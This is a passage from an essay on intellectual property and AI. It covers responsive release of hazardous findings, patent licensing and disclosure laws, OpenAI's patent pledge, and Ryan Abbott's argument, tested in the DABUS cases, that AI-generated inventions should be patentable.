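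Wasil and colleagues propose a "responsive release" system, meant to preserve scientists' credit for discoveries they do not publish. The scientists write up a finding, give it a verifiable timestamp and store it in an encrypted private repository, with a short statement of why they are withholding it. If another team publishes something sufficiently similar, the scientists release their own paper. If nobody does so within a set time, they can publish anyway.

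Robert Hooke set the precedent when he published his law of springs as an anagram so he could later prove he had found it first. The paper on responsive release also gives several drawbacks: two teams would probably have to share the credit, somebody has to decide what counts as similar, and useful safety information might stay hidden. The paper suggests an appeal process for the last problem.

Responsive release seems better suited to hazardous findings than a patent, because the lab normally discloses a finding only once the information is already out. But it offers no exclusivity. A sealed paper is not a publication, so it would not stop a rival from patenting the same method. The lab might then have to rely on the defence for companies that were already using the method commercially.

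A lab could get something similar from the patent system by filing an application and withdrawing it before the patent office publishes it. The lab would have an official filing date and up to 18 months to see whether anyone else published the method. This use of patent law would be modest, but more realistic than patenting the method and hoping that dangerous people respect the patent.

### Licences with conditions

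A patent owner can attach conditions to a licence. Calvin and Leung give the example of a company that refuses to license its patents to makers of autonomous weapons. Several companies could also pool their patents and license them only to developers who accept shared ethical or safety standards. A developer who refused would then lose access to every patent in the pool. The companies would have to be careful about antitrust law, since competitors who agree not to deal with someone can look like a cartel.

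Licence conditions can also annoy the people the company wants to attract. Facebook tried to add a term to the licence for React, its software for building web pages, that would revoke the licence of any user who ever sued it over patents. Facebook dropped the plan after developers objected. Safety conditions might be more popular, but they would still bind only people who need the licence and expect to get caught without it.

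### Disclosure that the law requires

Legislators could instead require labs to disclose information whether or not they want a patent. Trade secret exemptions are the usual obstacle. An article in Lawfare warns that the exemptions in some transparency bills could encourage companies to expect protection for their trade secrets even where the safety risks are serious. If that expectation is reasonable, a company could challenge a later disclosure law under the Takings Clause of the US Constitution, which protects private property. The article recommends balancing the exemption with a public interest exception.

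In *Reconciling Trade Secrets and AI Public Transparency*, Keller and Aplin are less keen on excluding areas of public interest from trade secret law, because they expect such exclusions to create uncertainty and work badly. In Europe, disclosure duties are already affecting the choice between patents and secrecy. In *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*, the law firm Steptoe advises developers that documentation duties under the EU AI Act can undermine secrecy, as can rivals who extract information from a model by questioning it.

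A disclosure law can limit who sees sensitive details. Cofone and Strandburg suggest showing them to an auditor or oversight body, and starting with low-risk information such as error rates, which can indicate whether a closer look is necessary. For a hazardous training method, a regulator could examine the details while the public learned only what risks the lab had found. The lab would have to trust the regulator to keep the method secret, but that is much less risky than publishing it.

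### What the labs do with their patents

In *Our approach to patents* (2025), OpenAI promises to use its patents "defensively", which normally means holding them to deter or answer lawsuits. The promise does not cover anyone who threatens or brings a claim against the company, helps someone else do so, or engages in "activities that harm us or our users".

The patent law firm MBHB had already criticised the pledge in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024). The firm argued that the exception for harm is broad enough to cover a competitor or even a critic, that a statement on a website does not bind OpenAI as a contract would, and that the promise might not survive a sale of the patents. The exception is indeed very broad, but the firm may be a little too dismissive of the website statement, since US courts sometimes hold patent owners to assurances that others have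 relied on.

OpenAI had few patents to make promises about. The law firm MBHB found only 11 granted US patents belonging to OpenAI in October 2024, while Microsoft had received over 1,800 in 2023. OpenAI may have had more applications that the patent office had not yet published. Its early patents include ones on connecting a language model to outside software and on generating images from text, both features that a customer can see. MBHB concluded that OpenAI was protecting its current models mainly as trade secrets.

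The exception for harm would probably let OpenAI sue a company that was using one of its patented methods dangerously. OpenAI would first have to patent the method, and then find out that somebody was using it.

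## Ryan Abbott's case for patenting what AI invents

Under US law, only a human can count as an inventor, so something new designed by an AI system may be unpatentable. Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey who is also a physician and patent attorney, argued in *I Think, Therefore I Invent* (Abbott, 2016) that the law should recognise the computer as the inventor and give the patent to the computer's owner. He made this case to the US patent office (Abbott, 2019) and developed it in his book *The Reasonable Robot* (2020). Abbott (2023) asked a Senate subcommittee to amend the Patent Act so that nobody could lose a patent because of how they made an invention.

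The proposal matters mostly for AI-generated inventions, those to which no human contributed enough to count as an inventor. If at least one human did, the invention is AI-assisted, and its owner can already patent it.

### From secrecy to disclosure

Under US law, an inventor must contribute to the "conception" of the invention, which means forming a definite idea of the complete, working invention. In the 2016 article, Abbott imagines someone who asks an engineer for a phone battery that lasts twice as long and provides some public schematics. If the engineer succeeds, the engineer is the inventor. A user who gives an AI the same request and gets back a finished design has done no more than the person who asked the engineer.

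Abbott's argument about secrecy then goes like this:

1. AI can do the work that would make a person an inventor.
2. If it does, and no human contributes enough, nobody can get a valid patent.
3. The owner will then keep the invention secret, or patent it and hide the AI's part.
4. If the law allowed a patent, the owner would disclose the invention instead.
5. The public would gain more from the disclosure than it lost from the exclusivity.

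Abbott's prediction about secrecy is cautious. He told the Senate that a ban on patenting AI inventions "may force" owners to keep them confidential, and he conceded in 2016 that quantitative evidence about the effects of such patents was lacking.

He has two other arguments, and either could succeed even if the one about secrecy fails. The first, which belongs to the reward theory, is that patents on AI output would encourage the people who build, buy and use machines to develop inventive AI, even though patents don't motivate the machines themselves. The second is about honesty. If people can put their names on whatever a machine produces, the title of inventor means less for those who earned it. Abbott does not think the AI itself deserves credit, since it has no interests of its own.

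Abbott would give the patent to the owner of the AI system, not to the AI itself, much as a farmer owns a calf born to the farmer's cow. If a company rents its model to customers, the company would own any resulting invention by default, not the customer who posed the problem. Abbott argues that a company such as IBM might restrict access to its Watson system if users got the patents. The parties could agree otherwise by contract, and they would probably need to, since often only the customer knows there is an invention to disclose.

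### The DABUS cases

Abbott and a group of patent lawyers tested the law by filing patent applications for two inventions, a food container and a flashing emergency light. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler said his AI system, DABUS, had generated both without a human inventor. The applications named DABUS as the inventor and Thaler as the person entitled to the patents.

In *Thaler v. Vidal* (2022), the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases, held that an inventor must be a natural person because the Patent Act calls inventors "individuals". Thaler had argued that patents on AI-generated inventions would encourage innovation and public disclosure. The court dismissed these policy arguments as speculative and found no support for them in the Act or the record. It did not decide whether inventions people make with AI's help can be patented. The Supreme Court declined to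 hear the case.

Abbott thinks the decision revived a rule that Congress had abolished. In the 1940s, US courts sometimes refused patents on inventions that came from long experimentation instead of a "flash of genius". In 1952 Congress provided that how an invention is made should not affect whether it can be patented. The Federal Circuit read that provision as applying only to whether an invention is obvious.

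The UK Supreme Court also ruled against Thaler, in December 2023. It held that DABUS could not be an inventor and that owning DABUS gave Thaler no right to a patent. The judges rejected the comparison with the calf because the rule behind it covers physical property, and an invention is not physical. They did not decide whether AI-generated inventions ought to be patentable, but they remarked that the result might well have been different if Thaler had claimed to be the inventor himself, using DABUS as a sophisticated tool.

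The applications went to 18 jurisdictions. By June 2023, according to Abbott, South Africa had granted the patents and Saudi Arabia had accepted an AI inventor, while Thaler had lost for good in the United States, Australia and Taiwan. The South African grant carries little weight because the country's patent office did not examine whether inventions deserved patents. In June 2024 Germany's Federal Court of Justice required a human inventor but let Thaler name himself and add that he had prompted DABUS to create the invention. Thaler has mostly failed to get DABUS recognised, but in some countries an AI's owner may still get a patent by naming a human.

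### Naming a human in the United States

The USPTO's *Revised Inventorship Guidance for AI-Assisted Inventions* (2025) describes AI systems as tools, comparable to laboratory equipment or research databases. Examiners must reject claims in any application that lists an AI as an inventor, but they generally presume that the named humans are the real inventors. The November 2025 guidance replaced a 2024 version that assessed the human's contribution with a test courts use for joint inventors. Rich and Borella (2025) see this as a change of emphasis by a new administration that is friendlier to patents, with no change in the underlying law.

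Calling AI a tool does not establish that anybody conceived the invention. Under the guidance, a human must have had "a specific, settled idea", and a general goal or research plan is not enough. An engineer who typed in a goal and received a finished design might argue that she was the first to recognise what the machine had produced. US courts have sometimes accepted recognition as a basis for inventorship, as Abbott noted in 2016. But the argument would be risky, because the same guidance requires the inventor of a new plant variety to have helped create the plant, not just to have appreciated that it was unique.

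The risk is greatest when the patent owner sues a company for infringement. The company can demand the prompts and logs and argue that the named engineer invented nothing. It would have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, but the patent office's guidance does not bind the judge.

Judge Lourie (2026) held in *Fortress Iron, LP v. Digger Specialties, Inc* that a patent is invalid if it lists the wrong inventors and the owner cannot correct the list. He upheld a ruling that two patents on pre-assembled cable railings were invalid. Fortress had named its owner and an employee as the inventors. During the lawsuit, it acknowledged that two people at a Chinese quality control company had also contributed, by fixing a problem with cables that rotated under tension. Fortress added one of them to the patents. It could not find the other, Hua-Ping Huang, and US law lets a court correct the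 list only after giving everyone concerned notice and a chance to be heard.

The case was about a missing human inventor and decided nothing about AI-generated inventions. Its rule is still worrying for owners of such inventions, because if no human conceived the invention, there is no correct name to substitute. Fortress's lawyers, Storm and May (2026), told the court in *Petition for Panel Rehearing and Rehearing En Banc* that the company had since found Huang and asked the patent office to add him. They also argued that the ruling would let any co-inventor wreck a patent by refusing to be named. Even if the court accepted that argument, it would not help an owner who has no human inventor to add.

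### A drug molecule

Suppose a drug company asks an AI for a molecule that blocks a certain protein. The AI proposes one, and it works without any change by the company's chemists. (In practice chemists often modify and select candidates, so one of them may well qualify as an inventor.)

The company can keep the molecule secret only until it starts selling the drug. Regulators and doctors need to know what the drug is, and chemists can analyze the pill. A patent would therefore bring the disclosure forward, perhaps by several years, but the public could learn the structure without one.

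The company has a much stronger argument about money. In 2016 Abbott cited a Tufts estimate of $2.55 billion for each approved drug, including the cost of failures and of capital. About 69% of that comes after testing in humans begins, though Abbott notes that experts dispute the total. AI can make a molecule cheaper to discover without making the trials cheaper. Without protection from copies, the company might abandon the molecule and leave it in its files. In that case, a patent would have brought out a secret, but by making the drug worth developing.

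Drug companies can also recover the cost of trials without a patent. US drug law already gives a new chemical drug five years of protection from most generic applications, whether a person or an AI invented it. Abbott suggests that governments may eventually have to rely more on this kind of exclusivity, which rewards testing a drug rather than inventing it.

### A factory process

Suppose a ceramics manufacturer lets an AI adjust the temperature and timing of its kilns. The AI finds a firing schedule that uses 20% less gas and produces identical tiles. No engineer had thought of the schedule or anything close to it.

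Under current US law, the manufacturer would have trouble getting a valid patent, so it keeps the schedule secret, which appears to fit Abbott's prediction. But if an engineer had discovered the same schedule, the manufacturer could have patented it and probably would not have. It could not tell from a rival's tiles whether the rival was copying, and a patent would have shown every rival how to save the gas. The selection objection from earlier therefore applies equally to inventions made by people and by machines, and changing the law on inventors would leave this process secret.

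Now suppose the new schedule leaves a distinctive crystal pattern in the tile, which would show that a rival had used the process but would not reveal the temperatures and timings. The manufacturer could then enforce a patent, although rivals could not easily work out the method. A patent might be the better choice if the manufacturer also expected its staff to leave and take the secret with them, or if it wanted to license the process to other factories.

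### Which inventions would move

Abbott's reform would therefore lead to an invention being disclosed only if no human contributed enough to be an inventor, the owner was unwilling to name one anyway, the invention could otherwise have stayed hidden, and a patent was worth more to the owner than secrecy. The ordinary firing schedule fails the last condition. The drug mostly fails the third, since it could have stayed hidden only if the company would otherwise have shelved it. The schedule that marks the tile could meet all four.

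Some evidence from software suggests that owners turn to secrecy when patents become harder to get. After the US Supreme Court restricted software patents in 2014, a lawyer quoted in the Trade Secrets Institute's *Rethinking Patents vs. Secrecy* (2014) said he was advising software companies to use secrecy far more than before. IPWatchdog's *Alternative Routes to Protection of Innovation* (2018) describes companies reconsidering patents for algorithms and diagnostic methods. This supports Abbott's prediction about what owners will do, but it is evidence of advice and plans and does not show how much knowledge the public lost.

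Owners can also hide the AI's part in an invention and keep the patent, as one of Abbott's examples shows. The computer scientist John Koza built an "Invention Machine" that evolved designs by trial and selection. It produced an improved controller, a device for regulating other machinery, and the US office granted a patent on it in January 2005. Koza told Abbott that a computer had created the whole invention, but that lawyers had advised the team to consider themselves the inventors. The patent disclosed how to build the controller but not the computer's part in inventing it.

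Koza's patent is a success under the disclosure theory. As more owners follow the same advice, fewer inventions stay secret, but more patent applications are dishonest. Abbott also cites a Siemens lawyer's account of inventions for which the company could not file patents, so not every owner is willing to take the risk. The 2025 guidance probably encourages more owners to take it.

### Abbott's replies to his critics

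IPWatchdog's *Professor Ryan Abbott on Why Patent Law Should Recognize AI Inventors* reports that many patent lawyers already tell clients to name themselves as inventors and trust that nobody will be able to prove otherwise. Abbott replies that naming a false inventor can make a US patent unenforceable. He also thinks it would be arbitrary to reward whoever first notices what the machine has done, who might be an intern at a large company or a visitor in someone's home. These are good reasons to want clearer rules, but they do not show that owners would otherwise choose secrecy.

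Other critics argue that if AI makes inventing cheap, society can offer inventors a smaller reward. Abbott accepted in 2016 that some software would be developed without patents, and that developers are often motivated by reputation or curiosity. He replied that additional financial incentives would still probably do more good than harm, because inventive AI is expensive to build and products are expensive to bring to market. The cost of bringing products to market is a convincing reason in the case of drugs. The cost of building AI has become a weaker reason, since companies can sell access to a model without owning what it invents, and they invested enormous sums in AI while the US courts were refusing patents on AI-generated inventions.

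Abbott thinks patents would probably also become concentrated in a few large firms. He imagines IBM's Watson listing every possible antibody, then matching one to each patient's cancer, so that IBM in effect patents the cure. He argues that society would get the cure and IBM would get twenty years of exclusivity in return for publishing it. If prices were too high, the government could force IBM to license the patents.

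That trade looks much worse if several companies have similar systems and the first to file is only a month ahead, as with any invention that others would soon have made. A machine could also get around part of the limit the Supreme Court set in Amgen's case by describing millions of antibodies one by one, though Abbott points out that it would still have to show a use for each.

### When every rival has an inventive machine

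Abbott also proposes making patents harder to get, in response to the concern that AI could make them too easy to obtain. To be patented, an invention must not be obvious to an ordinary skilled worker in its field. In *Everything Is Obvious*, which he sent to the patent office with his comments, Abbott argued that once such workers routinely use inventive AI, courts should judge obviousness by what a person with that AI, or the AI alone, would find obvious. One practical test would be whether standard AI could reproduce the invention with reasonable ease.

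This would prevent many of the patents that critics fear. If five companies could get the same molecule by asking the same model, none of them should have a patent on it. Little would be lost if any of them tried to keep it secret, because the others could find it too.

The inventions that still qualified would come from an unusual insight, a better model or, as Abbott thinks most likely, data that outsiders do not have. The kiln schedule might depend on ten years of the manufacturer's own temperature records. Rivals with the same AI but without those records could not easily find the schedule, which would help the manufacturer show that it was not obvious but would also make it easier to keep secret. The higher standard would remove patents that the public does not need, but it would not make secrecy less attractive for the inventions that still qualified.

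Abbott accepts that AI might eventually make every invention obvious, which would end patents in their present form. He told the Senate that there would then be less reason to grant exclusivity in exchange for disclosure, because others could rediscover or reverse engineer inventions more easily. In 2023 he thought this was probably a long way off. AI has improved very quickly since then, and a patent granted today may still be in force when the invention becomes trivial to reproduce.

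### Secrecy without an inventor

Owners of AI-generated inventions already have legal protection if they keep the inventions secret. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act does not require a human creator, so the kiln schedule can qualify even though nobody in the factory conceived it. Its owner can therefore have a trade secret under US law but perhaps not a valid patent, which gives Abbott's argument some force.

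Trade secret protection has limits that matter more for AI output than for most secrets. Information does not qualify if others can readily find it by honest means, and a rival might get the same answer by asking the same model an ordinary question. A company may also find it hard to argue that it took reasonable steps to keep the result secret if it put its process data in prompts to an outside AI provider that had not promised confidentiality.

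### Other rights and duties

A legislature could offer AI-generated inventions a shorter period of exclusivity. Because TRIPS requires at least twenty years for patents, this would have to be a separate right, perhaps like Germany's utility model, which lasts for up to ten. The public could freely use each disclosed invention sooner, but fewer owners would disclose theirs. With the figures from the earlier example, an owner who could keep an invention secret for ten years would choose a ten-year right only if it had at least a 79% chance of being enforceable, compared with 58% for a twenty-year patent. A drug company might use up most of the ten years before it was allowed to sell its drug, unless the term began when the drug was approved.

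Abbott would require applicants to disclose when an AI contributed to conception. The patent office could use these disclosures to tell when AI had become the normal way to invent in a field, and raise the standard for obviousness there. Under current law, however, an applicant who answers honestly could lose the patent. The requirement would work much better if Congress also allowed patents on AI-generated inventions.

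Owners who only want to keep using an invention can choose defensive publication, which requires no inventor. Abbott's 2016 article mentions projects such as All Prior Art, which use computers to publish vast numbers of possible inventions. He suggests that a published list of every antibody sequence could block later patents on the structures, though researchers could still discover new uses for them. A drug company would be reluctant to publish its molecule before paying for trials, because it could lose its own chance of a patent. If the kiln owner published its invention, competitors would get the gas savings for free.
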